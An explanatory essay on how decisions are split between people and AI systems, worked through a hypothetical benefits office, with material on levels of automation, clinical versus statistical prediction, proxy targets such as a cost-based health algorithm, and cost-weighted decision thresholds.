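# Human judgement and the risks of handoffs in AI-assisted decision pipelines

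## The steps of a decision and the points where work changes hands

Many organisations now split the work of a single decision between people and AI systems. Software marks a suspicious patch on a scan and a radiologist rules on it. A model scores a loan application and a loan officer signs it off. A programmer approves a change that a coding assistant wrote. Each of these is a decision pipeline, a sequence of steps leading to a decision in which each step uses what the previous one produced. A pipeline can fail because a machine has taken over a step that needed a person. It can also fail when every step is sound, because something is lost when the case passes from one step to the next.

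Some steps are mechanical, meaning that a fixed procedure determines the output from the inputs, and the same inputs give the same output whoever runs it. Adding up a year's payments is mechanical whether a clerk or a computer does it, and so is running a fixed scoring model, however complicated its arithmetic. Other steps require judgement, a choice that no agreed procedure settles, such as what to aim for, how to weigh one kind of error against another, or whether a case is an exception.

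### A benefits office

A hypothetical benefits office wants to find which of 10,000 claims it has overpaid. It has overpaid on 500 of them, but nobody knows which. A statistical model scores every claim, and software flags those that score above a threshold the office chose beforehand. The software flags 80% of the overpaid claims and 10% of the correctly paid ones.

| | Overpaid | Correct | All |
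|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 950 | 1,350 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 8,550 | 8,650 |
| All | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The 950 are false positives (cases wrongly flagged) and the 100 are false negatives (cases wrongly passed over). Only about 30% of the flags are right (400 out of 1,350), which may look poor for a model that finds four in five overpaid claims. This happens because correct claims outnumber overpaid ones by 19 to 1, so wrongly flagging a tenth of the correct claims produces more than twice as many flags as rightly flagging four fifths of the overpaid ones. The flag is still informative, because a claim picked at random has a 5% chance of being overpaid, a flagged claim about 30%, and an unflagged one a little over 1%.

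The model makes 1,050 errors, while an office that flagged nothing would make only 500, all of them missed overpayments. The office is better off with the model only if missing an overpayment is sufficiently worse than troubling a claimant who did nothing wrong. Somebody has to decide how much worse it is, because the table doesn't show that, and this decision is a good first example of judgement.

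### Four functions, and how far to automate each

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides such a process into four functions that a machine can take over, a division now standard among engineers who study how people work with machines: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. In the benefits office, these are collecting forms and payroll data, computing the score, deciding whether the claimant owes money, and sending the letter that recovers it. A system can automate each function to a different degree. The office automates the collecting and scoring almost completely, leaves the decision on a flagged claim to a person, and then automates the letter, so whether the decision is automated depends on which step is meant.

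The usual scale for the degree of automation has ten levels and comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. From level 7 upwards the computer acts without waiting. It always reports to the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for a report at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

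The step from 5 to 6 corresponds to a distinction that recurs throughout the debate on oversight, between a human in the loop, who must approve each decision, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) draws the distinction slightly more loosely, between people active inside the system's operating cycle and people supervising from outside it. The practical difference is that if the person does nothing, the case waits with a human in the loop but goes ahead with a human on the loop.

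The office's flagged claims are at level 5, because a person must approve each demand for repayment before it goes out. The other 8,650 claims are at about level 8, because the software closes the check and people find out only if they ask. A manager who tells the public that a person approves every decision is right only if leaving a claim alone does not count as a decision. Of the claims left alone, 100 are overpaid.

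Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects that a single scale from human control to computer control suggests that more automation always means less human control. He quotes Sheridan's own later remark that the levels "have been taken more seriously than were expected". He proposes separate axes for automation and human control, so that a design can score high on both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated and lets the surgeon cut more precisely than an unaided hand could. An airbag is also highly automated but allows no human control, because there is no time for it. In the benefits office, a screen that fetches a claimant's payslips and lays them out by month would add automation and give the person using it more control over the case.

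Shneiderman also reads the four-function model as another route to full automation, which seems less fair. Parasuraman and colleagues offered it as a basis for deciding what to automate and how far, and their main criterion was how automation affects the people who do the rest of the work. They wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", which is a reason to stop short of full automation in some cases.

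### Replacing a person with a machine

In *The Concept of Handoff as a Model for Ethical Analysis and Design*, Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum argue that when an organisation swaps one component for another that does the same job, the whole system changes, including its values, in ways that matter ethically and politically. Goldenfein, Mulligan and Nissenbaum (2019) applied this to cars in *Through the Handoff Lens*. A driverless car, a car with driver assistance and a car connected to a network all do the same job, getting a passenger across town, but they differ in who controls the journey, how much privacy the passenger keeps and where responsibility falls.

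The analysis has five parts: what the system does, what its components are (people included), where they connect, how they act on one another, and what set off the change. *Algorithmic Transparency and Participation through the Handoff Lens* (Abdu, Chambers and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the United States census. The Census Bureau must keep individual answers confidential. Until 2010 its statisticians did so by swapping some records and suppressing others, and they kept the details of the method secret. For 2020 the function stayed the same on paper, but the Bureau adopted differential privacy, which adds random noise to the published figures and puts a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn about one person.

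The new system also replaced many small decisions by statisticians about particular records with a few abstract ones, above all the value of epsilon, the number that sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. Computer scientists gained influence, and demographers who had understood the old system could no longer follow the new one with confidence. The Bureau had previously published the population of each census block (its smallest unit of geography) exactly as counted, but now it altered the figures for every area smaller than a state. It turned down a request from the National Congress of American Indians to exempt state-level data for tribal areas. One gain was that the Bureau could finally publish its method without weakening the privacy protection.

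Abdu and colleagues reconstructed this single case from public documents, and it concerns the replacement of one technique by another, with people working in both. It does not prove that every substitution shifts values. Replacing a clerk's addition with a computer's probably shifts very little. The case does show where to look for such shifts, and in the benefits office an obvious place is the selection of claims. Experienced clerks used to pick out claims that struck them as odd, and the model now performs what looks like the same function. But the clerks' sense of what was odd varied from desk to desk and could take in a remark on the phone. Now a manager and a software supplier have fixed one standard for all 10,000 claims, and a clerk who disagrees with it has no obvious way to change it.

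Mulligan and Nissenbaum use "handoff" to mean the replacement itself, which happens once in an office, when it installs the model. In everyday use, the word also means the point at which a case passes between a person and an automated system, in either direction, along with the information and authority to act on it. These handoffs happen thousands of times a year in the same office, and they are where individual cases go wrong.

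### One claim, from form to appeal

For example, a cleaner receives her February wages late, in March, together with her March wages. Under the office's rules, wages count in the month the claimant earned them, so her benefit was correct. On the form, she enters the total she received in March and explains the late payment in the comments.

Intake software turns the form into a record, which is a handoff from a person to a system. The comment stays on the form because the record has no field for it. The model then computes a score of 0.74 from the record, on a scale from 0 to 1, against a threshold of 0.6. A routing rule determines which cases the system settles automatically and which go to a person. Here, every case that scores above the threshold goes to a person, which specialists call deferral. Creating the record, scoring it and routing the case all happen inside the software, with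 no handoff between them.

The case now passes from the system to a reviewer, who must accept, change or reject its recommendation. A recommendation can be a score, a flag, a label or a proposed action. Here the reviewer's screen shows a label, "probable overpayment, March income", and a button to confirm it. A decision that departed from the label would be an override. The reviewer has a long queue, sees an income figure that is high for March, and confirms the label. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite other available evidence against it, may contribute to such errors. It is not needed to explain this one, because the evidence against the label was never shown on the screen.

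That click returns the case to the software, which calculates the debt, produces a letter and schedules a deduction from the next payment. The case passes to the cleaner when she receives the letter, and she has a month to appeal. She appeals online, so the case goes back to the software, which sends it to an appeals officer. The officer opens the file and finds a score, a label and a colleague's confirmation, which make the cleaner look like one of the 400 even though she is one of the 950 false positives. By then the case has crossed between people and software six times.

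### What a case can lose on the way

The most obvious loss in a handoff is information. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) uses "handover" for any transfer of responsibility for an unfinished task, and counts handovers among the most frequent sites of critical error in high-stakes work. The evidence for that comes largely from hospitals, aviation and chemical plants, where one shift of people often hands over to the next, but the paper's explanation of the cause also applies well to AI-assisted pipelines. System records are precise and timestamped, but they hold only what somebody built them to capture, so they miss conversation, intent and context. The cleaner's comment was lost this way. People's own accounts include those things, but people also leave things out and misremember.

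Bishop and colleagues tested whether combining a person's handoff report with the system's log helps. Participants worked on a task under time pressure and with interruptions, then wrote a report for a successor. Across 13 pairs of reports and logs, the combined version preserved more of what a successor would need than either source alone. The sample is small, and the team scored the documents without watching anyone take over the work, so the benefit to an actual successor is an estimate.

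People are less likely to notice when a handoff drops uncertainty than when it drops a fact. The routing step marks a score of 0.61 and a score of 0.99 alike as "flagged", and the reviewer's screen labels both "probable", though about 70% of the office's flags are wrong. After the reviewer clicks, the word "probable" is dropped too, and the letter states the debt as fact. Bishop and colleagues describe a related problem with summaries that a language model writes from mixed sources: the recipient cannot tell which statements the system's records confirm, which rest on somebody's memory, and which the two sources disagree about.

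A handoff can also use up time. Whoever receives a case has to work out what the sender already knew, and the poorer the file, the longer that takes. If the office allows a reviewer five minutes and finding the original form takes ten, the reviewer will seldom look at it. Shneiderman notes that medical, legal and financial decisions, unlike airbag deployment, often leave time to reflect or consult a colleague, but reviewers have that time only if their queue allows it.

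People may receive a case without the authority to fix what is wrong with it. Suppose the reviewer can reject a flag but cannot pause the deduction while somebody rings the employer, and the appeals officer can cancel this one debt but cannot get a new field added to the record. The next claimant with late wages will then be treated the same way.

Last, people can lose track of who decides. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser distinguish having final authority over a decision from appearing to have it, and people can have either one without the other. The Boeing 737 MAX is an extreme case. Shneiderman recounts that its designers were so sure of one automatic flight-control system that the manual did not mention it, and nobody had trained the pilots to switch to manual override.

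Adding a person does not fix this by itself. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that a person in a pipeline could fill many different roles, and they want regulators to choose among them deliberately. Otherwise policymakers fall into what Crootof and colleagues call the MABA-MABA trap, after the old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at", in which they see an algorithm do something badly and respond by adding a human. In the benefits office, nobody has told the reviewer whether the job is to investigate the claim afresh, catch obvious blunders or sign the letter. The reviewer assumes that the model has already checked the income, while the manager who bought the model assumes that the reviewer checks it.

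## Which steps can be mechanical and which call for judgement

Psychologists began comparing human judgement with fixed procedures decades before AI systems reached benefits offices. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether the clinical or the statistical method is right more often when both start from the same facts. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend. With the clinical method, somebody reads the file, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and forms an opinion. With the statistical or mechanical method, somebody enters the facts into a formula and accepts the result.

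A formula usually predicts at least as well as an expert. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, found across 136 studies that the mechanical method almost always did as well as the clinical method, which relies on expert judgement, or better. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), put the mechanical method's average advantage at about 10%. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, so in more than half of them the gap was small or favoured the clinical method. These findings don't mean that experts predict badly. Even a formula that only matches an expert is useful, because it costs far less to run.

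*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes parole decisions in Pennsylvania. Interviewers met prisoners who were up for parole and rated their risk of future crime, and the parole board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. Within a year, about a quarter of the people released had failed, which could mean anything from breaking a parole condition to committing a new crime. None of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation with failure above 0.06, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula that used only the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of broken prison rules reached 0.22. The formula also predicted poorly, but it did better than interviewers who had the same information and much more.

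One might object that the prisoners with the worst ratings mostly stayed in prison, so nobody learned whether the interviewers were right about them. Dawes and colleagues reply that sceptics need a new excuse for every study. For parole, the objection seems stronger than that reply allows, but it does not explain the results for bank loan officers, who tried to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The outcome was known for every firm, and the officers were right 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a formula.

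### Why a formula combines facts better

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, looked for the cause by building formulas that imitated people. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the patients' scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses, so each formula could contain only the psychologist's usual way of weighing the scores. The typical formula still had a correlation of 0.31 with the diagnosis, compared with 0.28 for the typical psychologist.

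An equation from earlier research shows where the difference comes from:

Psychologist's accuracy = (G × Re × Rs) + (C × √(1 − Re²) × √(1 − Rs²))

Formula's accuracy = G × Re

Re (0.46 here) measures how well the best possible weighted sum of the scores predicts the diagnosis. Rs (0.77) measures how well a weighted sum predicts the psychologist's ratings, and G (0.68) measures how closely the two weighted sums agree. C (0.08) is the insight term, which is positive if a psychologist's departures from their own usual weights tend to capture what the best weighted sum misses.

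The formula's accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The psychologist keeps 77% of that, or 0.24, and loses 0.07 by departing from their own weights, whether through boredom, tiredness or a mistaken hunch. The insight term adds 0.05, for a total of 0.29 (Goldberg's own average is 0.28, and the difference is rounding). So the psychologists did see something in the scores that a weighted sum leaves out, but on average their inconsistency lowered their accuracy slightly more than the insight raised it.

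Averaging several people's judgements also reduces inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists, the correlation rose to 0.35, better than the typical formula that imitated a single psychologist. But few offices can get 29 opinions on every case, and a simple formula that added three of the scales and subtracted two others reached 0.44, compared with 0.39 for the best single psychologist.

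A weighted sum can stand in for an expert, even though experts often say that they look at how facts fit together. Rorer, in *A Circuitous Route to Bootstrapping Selection Procedures*, tested this with a computer that judged imaginary applicants by eleven known rules. One rule was to avoid anyone with a single weak score, and another multiplied the scores together. A weighted sum reproduced the multiplying rule's decisions with a correlation of 0.88. The approximation fails if one fact reverses the meaning of another, but Rorer's institute had looked for realistic examples for over ten years and found very few.

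The cleaner's claim comes close to being one. A high March total normally suggests an overpayment, but here it doesn't, because the comment shows that part of the total is February's wages.

### What people still supplied

Jack Sawyer's review *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966) separated collecting facts from combining them, two jobs that the debate had treated as one. The evidence against experts concerns how they combine facts. Either job can use human judgement or a fixed procedure. For instance, an interviewer uses judgement to form an impression of a prisoner, but a formula can still combine that impression with the number of convictions.

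Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, which Dawes and colleagues summarise, shows the difference. Pathologists looked at biopsy slides, rated each on nine features and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating was almost unrelated to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the same pathologists' nine ratings modestly predicted survival. The formula depended on the useful information the pathologists had seen on the slides, which they lost when they formed their overall rating.

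Goldberg concluded that where good records of outcomes exist, a person should work like a scientist, finding new facts that improve predictions and devising better procedures for combining those facts.

People can also notice a rare fact that settles a case. In Meehl's example, a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then somebody learns that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would now disregard the 90%. The formula can't adjust because broken legs are so rare that none occurred in the cases used to build it, so it has no term for them. The cleaner's comment is the same kind of fact. If it is true, her benefit was correct, whatever else is in the record.

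Many facts that look like broken legs don't justify overriding the formula. Robyn Dawes tested this on his colleagues at the University of Oregon who selected graduate students in psychology. He told them that a formula would screen out the weakest applicants before they saw the files, but he secretly sent them the files of any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have a special strength that grades and test scores missed. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, there was an applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test covered one committee in one year and shows only whom it would have admitted, not who would have done well. But it shows that a fact can be true, unusual and relevant without changing the right answer. Rorer adds that, in Sawyer's review, people who saw the formula's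 prediction and were free to improve on it still did worse than the formula alone.

### Predicting an outcome and deciding what it is worth

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb use "judgement" more narrowly in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018). They define prediction as working out what is or will be the case, and judgement as working out the payoffs, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each situation. In their terms, an interviewer's guess about whether a prisoner will reoffend is still a prediction, even though a person makes it. Judgement would be deciding how to weigh a year of somebody's freedom against a given risk of a burglary.

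The psychologists compared how well people and formulas predict when the goal is already fixed, so their results don't show who should set the goal.

Even if a model flagged exactly the 500 overpaid claims, the benefits office would still have to decide whether to recover a small sum from someone who would then miss a rent payment, and whether to treat an overpayment differently if the office itself caused it. Better prediction can add to this work, because an office that can tell two kinds of claimant apart has to decide whether to treat them differently. Agrawal and colleagues find that prediction and judgement complement each other as long as the judgement is not too difficult.

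A step might be given to a person because that person has information the system lacks, because the step involves weighing values, because the claimant has a right to a human decision, or because somebody has to answer for the result. Better software does not affect all of these reasons in the same way.

### When the person has information the system lacks

This explains most exceptions to Meehl's finding. Dawes and colleagues report that intensive-care doctors predicted better than a scoring system called APACHE-II, but the doctors had examined the patients, taken histories and looked at X-rays. They had more facts than the system, so the comparison could not show that they were better at combining facts. A later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did. Dawes and colleagues recommend this approach in general, with facts that experts think are important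 being put into the model to test whether they matter.

For a long time, people had to turn facts into numbers or categories before a statistical model could use them. Dawes and colleagues noted in 1993 that nearly every input to such a model depended on some human coding. Language models have weakened that limit because they can process free-text comments, payslips and transcripts directly. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in the US state of Nevada for a tool that reads hearing transcripts and documentary evidence in disputes over unemployment benefit. The tool would recommend that the state approve, deny or modify the claim, and a human referee would sign or revise the ruling. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

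The plan shows that a public agency was prepared to have software do the kind of reading that used to be the main argument for having a person there, though it doesn't show that the tool's recommendations are accurate. In the benefits office, a language model that read the cleaner's comment could send her claim back with a note that the wages were late, and the reviewer would no longer have an advantage in reading the form.

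But language models do not necessarily share the benefits of formulas. Goldberg's formulas did better than the psychologists because they applied the same weights every time. Crootof and colleagues likewise count consistency among the strengths of algorithms, since a trained model should give the same output for the same input. Many language models, however, choose their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to different recommendations on different runs. Reading a whole file and forming an overall view is also much closer to the clinical method than to a weighted sum. An office could use a language model to extract the facts, such as whether wages were late and for which month, and a fixed rule to combine them, roughly as Sawyer's distinction suggests.

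Some information is not in any file. Somebody may have to phone the employer, or notice during a call that the cleaner did not understand the question on the form. Crootof and colleagues add that experts use tacit knowledge that they cannot put into rules, and that people can cope with unfamiliar situations, as a driver would steer around a kangaroo despite never having seen one. More capable systems will probably take over some of this too, but how much is uncertain.

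A person can add information only if they have some that the model lacks. The reviewer who confirmed the cleaner's debt saw only the model's input and output, so the argument that people have extra information does not apply in that case, even with today's software. It would apply if the reviewer had the form and the time to read it.

### The cost of keeping a person who predicts worse

The case against keeping people in the process is strongest when the system makes fewer mistakes than a person with the same information. Keeping the person then means more mistakes, which harm claimants, patients and prisoners. In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state what they call the golden rule of predictive modelling: formulas are at least as reliable as experts who have the same evidence, and typically more so.

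Suppose the benefits office compares its reviewers with a program that matches payslip dates to claim months. Of the 950 correct claims that the model wrongly flagged, the reviewers clear 475 and the program clears 700, and both miss the same number of real overpayments. The office would demand money from 475 people who do not owe it if it kept the reviewers, and from 250 if it used the program. It would need a good reason to send the extra 225 demands, and a preference for having a person look at each claim is hardly enough.

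People are not reliably fairer than automated systems, either. Crootof and colleagues cite research showing that American juvenile court judges gave longer sentences, on average, in the week after the local university football team unexpectedly lost. They also describe the legal scholar Orly Lobel's proposal to bar people from some automated decisions where human involvement would add errors and bias. As of 2023, they knew of no law that did so. They note that mandatory sentencing laws were an earlier attempt to limit human discretion, and that American courts later gave judges much of it back.

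Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to arguments of this kind. They say that showing that people are flawed does not show that machines would do better, because decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. The objection is a good one for some steps, such as deciding whether to pursue a debt from somebody whose child has just died. It has little force for working out which month the cleaner earned her wages in, and many steps in a pipeline are like that. It also does not excuse an office from measuring how often its reviewers are wrong.

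### When the step weighs values

Weighing missed overpayments against wrongful demands takes judgement, however accurate the model is. People can often decide on that weighting once, in advance, rather than reviewing every claim. Crootof and colleagues give the example of American workers' compensation, where tables fix the payment for a given injury and allow no adjustment for the individual. A clerk or a computer can apply these tables equally well.

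The drawback of fixed rules is that the people who write them cannot foresee every case. If the benefits office's rule is to recover every overpayment at a fixed rate, the deduction will sooner or later mean eviction for some claimant. Unless the rule already has a hardship clause with a precise test, somebody with authority has to decide whether that case is an exception. Fixed rules treat people more equally, while discretion suits unusual cases better, and choosing how much of each to have is a value judgement.

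Software could instead learn the values from past decisions, by estimating how managers have traded one harm against another, much as Goldberg's formulas learned how psychologists weighed test scores. It might apply those weights more consistently than the managers do, but it would also copy weights that the office never thought about and could not defend, such as a habit of pressing harder on claimants who do not complain. A language model could identify such a habit and generate a good argument for changing it. The decision to adopt the change still belongs to whoever has the authority to make it, and greater accuracy does not give a model that authority.

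### Whether people have a right to a human decision

Some people think a person should make certain decisions even if software would make them better. A piece in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, argues that bureaucracies have enormous power and owe people a chance to plead their case to somebody who can grasp what losing benefits is like. The piece also cites *Morgan v. United States* for the principle that whoever hears a case must be the one who decides it.

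*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) notes that European law has adopted such a right and that American law is moving the same way, but that no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq finds none of the possible justifications for the right adequate. Huq would rather give people a right to better decisions, whether a person or a machine makes them. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) also concludes that the right has failed, both to make decisions accurate and to protect dignity, and calls for other legal means of fostering human agency. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) had already proposed one such means, a right to challenge an AI system's decision.

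The disagreement is about whether being heard matters apart from the result. If the cleaner cares only about her money, she should prefer whichever appeal process makes fewer mistakes. But she has received a letter accusing her of taking money she was not due, and she might reasonably also want to explain herself to somebody who can understand why the accusation is insulting and can withdraw it.

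But deciding by formula can show people a kind of respect that deciding by committee does not. Dawes and colleagues report that the Oregon psychologists later published their admissions formula, with the chance of admission for each score above the cut-off. Some people called this dehumanising, but the psychologists thought it more honest than taking a fee from applicants who had no chance.

The argument from dignity, even if fully accepted, applies to only a small part of the pipeline. The reviewer who clicked "confirm" never heard from the cleaner and did not read what she wrote, so that click did nothing for her dignity. The argument supports having a person at the appeal who has time to listen and the power to cancel the debt. More accurate software does not weaken this argument, but a change in public attitudes might. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually demand that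 AI make government decisions.

### When somebody has to answer for the result

An official who makes a wrong decision may still have to explain it. Crootof and colleagues say one advantage of human decision-makers is that we can question them and ask for their reasons, although researchers dispute how far those reasons are rationalisations after the event. Language models now produce fluent reasons too, so writing an explanation no longer separates people from software. The more important difference is that a person or an organisation can pay compensation, lose a job or a licence, and be made to change the procedure.

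A person can answer for a decision without being present when it is made. A manager can answer for the 8,650 claims that the software closed without human review, provided she approved the rule, can find out how often it goes wrong and can change it. A signature from someone without those powers provides much less accountability. Under the Nevada plan, the agency investigates the discrepancy if a referee disagrees with the tool, but a referee who agrees only has to sign. Agreeing is therefore easier, and a referee who has spent five minutes on a ruling may not be able to defend it well.

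Crootof and colleagues give a longer list of nine roles that a person in the loop might serve, which can overlap. In a corrective role, the person catches errors, fits a general recommendation to a particular situation or counteracts bias. In a resilience role, they take over or shut the system down when it breaks. The justificatory role is to give reasons, the dignitary role is to protect the dignity of the person affected, and the accountability role is to be someone others can hold responsible. A person may also stand in for human values, slow the process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users deal with the system.

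Most of these correspond to one of the reasons above, but resilience is a separate reason. An office may want staff who can process claims by hand when the software fails, even if they are normally slower and less accurate than the software. The list doesn't include setting the office's goals, probably because it describes people's roles inside a running system and offices mostly set their goals beforehand.

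The roles also require different resources. Someone who corrects errors needs information the model did not have, while someone who hears an appeal needs time and the power to change the outcome. If an office gives one reviewer all of these roles and five minutes per claim, the reviewer will probably do none of them well.

For the benefits office, the reasons fall at different steps:

| Step | Reason for a person | What would remove that reason |
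|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to look for and setting the threshold | It weighs harm to claimants against lost money | Greater accuracy would not; people with authority have to choose |
| Turning the form into a record | A person can read the comment, which the record omits | Software that reliably carries comments and attachments into the record |
| Scoring the claim and applying the routing rule | None, once people have chosen the model and the rule | Does not apply |
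| Checking a flagged claim | A reviewer can read the form or ring the employer | A system with the same evidence that makes fewer errors on claims with known answers |
| Deciding whether hardship justifies an exception | It weighs values in a case that the rule does not settle | A rule, approved by people with authority, that covers the case |
| Calculating the debt and producing the letter | None, if the earlier decisions are sound | Does not apply |
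| Hearing the appeal | The claimant may have a right to be heard by a person | The claimant's free choice of an automated appeal, or a public decision that no such right exists |
| Answering for the whole process | Somebody must explain errors, compensate people and change the procedure | Greater accuracy would not; it would only mean fewer errors to answer for |

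## What people settle before the model runs: the target, the threshold and the record

By the time the reviewer in the benefits office opens the cleaner's claim, other people have already made most of the choices that put it on the screen. They chose what the model should predict, set the score above which the software flags a claim, and designed the record from which the model computes that score. The reviewer can reject the label but cannot see these choices. A mistake in one of them can affect all 10,000 claims, whereas a reviewer's mistake harms one claimant.

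### A measurable stand-in for what people want

A model learns from past cases with known answers, so it can only predict something that somebody has recorded. Often the records don't contain what an organisation wants to know, so the developers train the model to predict something recorded that usually correlates with it.

American hospitals and insurers use software to find patients who will need a lot of care, so that they can offer them extra help early. How ill somebody is is hard to sum up in one number, but billing systems record what their treatment cost. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used program that predicts cost for this reason. According to slides by one of the team, posted online by the insurer SCAN Health Plan, the program reaches 70 million patients a year.

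The team used the records of about 50,000 patients at one large teaching hospital to compare Black and White patients with the same score. The Black patients were considerably sicker, though the two groups should have been about equally ill if the score measured need. The hospital automatically selected patients for extra help if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8.

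The program predicted cost well for both groups. But Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. This lower spending made them look healthier than they were.

Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected automatically. When the team simulated replacing the healthiest White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients from below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin, that share rose to 46.5%. No real model would get that far, because it would have to predict illness, while the simulation used the patients' actual illnesses. When the team trained new models on the same data, Black patients made up 14% of the top group if the target was cost and 27% if it was the number of active chronic conditions. The team also worked with the program's developer on a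 target that combined cost and health, which removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients at a given score.

In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule that requires hospitals and insurers with federal funding to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. Under the rule, they still choose what the tools predict.

The study covers one program at one hospital, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it does show why a reviewer would be unlikely to catch it. A doctor who sees one patient's score can't tell that the program scores patients of that kind too low, because the pattern appears only when someone compares thousands of patients on a measure of health that the program didn't use.

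The benefits office has a similar problem. It wants to find overpaid claims, but its records show only the claims on which it demanded money and never cancelled the debt. In those records, people who were too busy or frightened to appeal look the same as people who owed the money. If the cleaner does not appeal, the supplier will use her claim as an example of an overpayment when it next trains the model, and the model will learn to give higher scores to people whose wages arrive late.

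### How a threshold weighs one error against another

Suppose that the model's score for a claim is p, the true probability that the office has overpaid it. Write C_FP for the cost of a false positive, here the harm of wrongly stopping a correct claim, and C_FN for the cost of a false negative, the loss from missing an overpayment. If correct decisions cost nothing, then:

Expected cost of stopping the claim = (1 − p) × C_FP

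Expected cost of leaving it alone = p × C_FN

Stopping the claim is the cheaper choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If wrongly stopping a correct claim is three times as bad as missing an overpayment, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. If missing an overpayment is three times as bad, the threshold is 0.25. With the same model and the same claims, a claim with a 50% chance of being overpaid goes through at the first threshold and is stopped at the second.

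The choice can determine whether the model is worth using. If the office stopped every flagged claim, the model would produce 950 false positives and 100 false negatives. With a weight of 3 for a wrongful stop and 1 for a missed overpayment, these errors would total 2,950, compared with 500 for flagging nothing. With the weights reversed, the model's errors would total 1,250, compared with 1,500 for flagging nothing.

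Every threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a missed rent payment and a sum of public money, even when an office refuses to choose one because the two are hard to put on the same scale. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) calculates this kind of ratio for medicine, where a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19 false positives for each true positive, and argues that the threshold should be chosen on medical rather than statistical grounds. Managers who dislike setting a ratio could compare how several thresholds would affect claimants and pick the result they are prepared to defend.

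In practice, people often set the threshold without weighing the costs of the two errors. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, points out that standard learning methods aim for the fewest errors and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, trace the cost-based rule back to medical research from 1975 and find that later practice has mostly not followed it. They call 0.5 a convention, which makes sense if the two errors are equally bad and the model is right. An engineer who leaves the threshold at 0.5 is treating wrongly taking money from a claimant as exactly as bad as missing an overpayment, probably without meaning to.

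Experts also set thresholds without explaining them. American guidelines recommend preventive treatment for women whose predicted chance of breast cancer within five years is above 1.7%. By the formula, this threshold implies that a missed case is about 58 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. That ratio may well be right, but Dominitz and Manski found no rationale for the threshold in the documentation, and they think it odd that the threshold does not vary with age or other illnesses.

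The right threshold can differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the whole amount when it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% of the amount when it approves an honest one. If it refuses a payment, it gains $20 if the payment was fraudulent and loses $20 if it was honest, because refusing an honest payment annoys the customer. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment if the chance of fraud is above 23%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above about 4%. A benefits office that uses one threshold for all claims treats missing an overpayment of 40 as being as serious as missing one of 4,000.

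The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. If the flag only leads somebody to read the form, it does little harm, so the office can set a lower threshold for that than for stopping a payment. But if reviewers confirm nearly every flag, the flag in effect stops the payment, and the office should use the higher threshold. Correct decisions can have costs too. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a version of the rule in which detaining a defendant has a cost whether or not he would have committed a crime. Detention is then worthwhile only if the risk of a crime is greater than the cost of detention divided by the cost of the crime.

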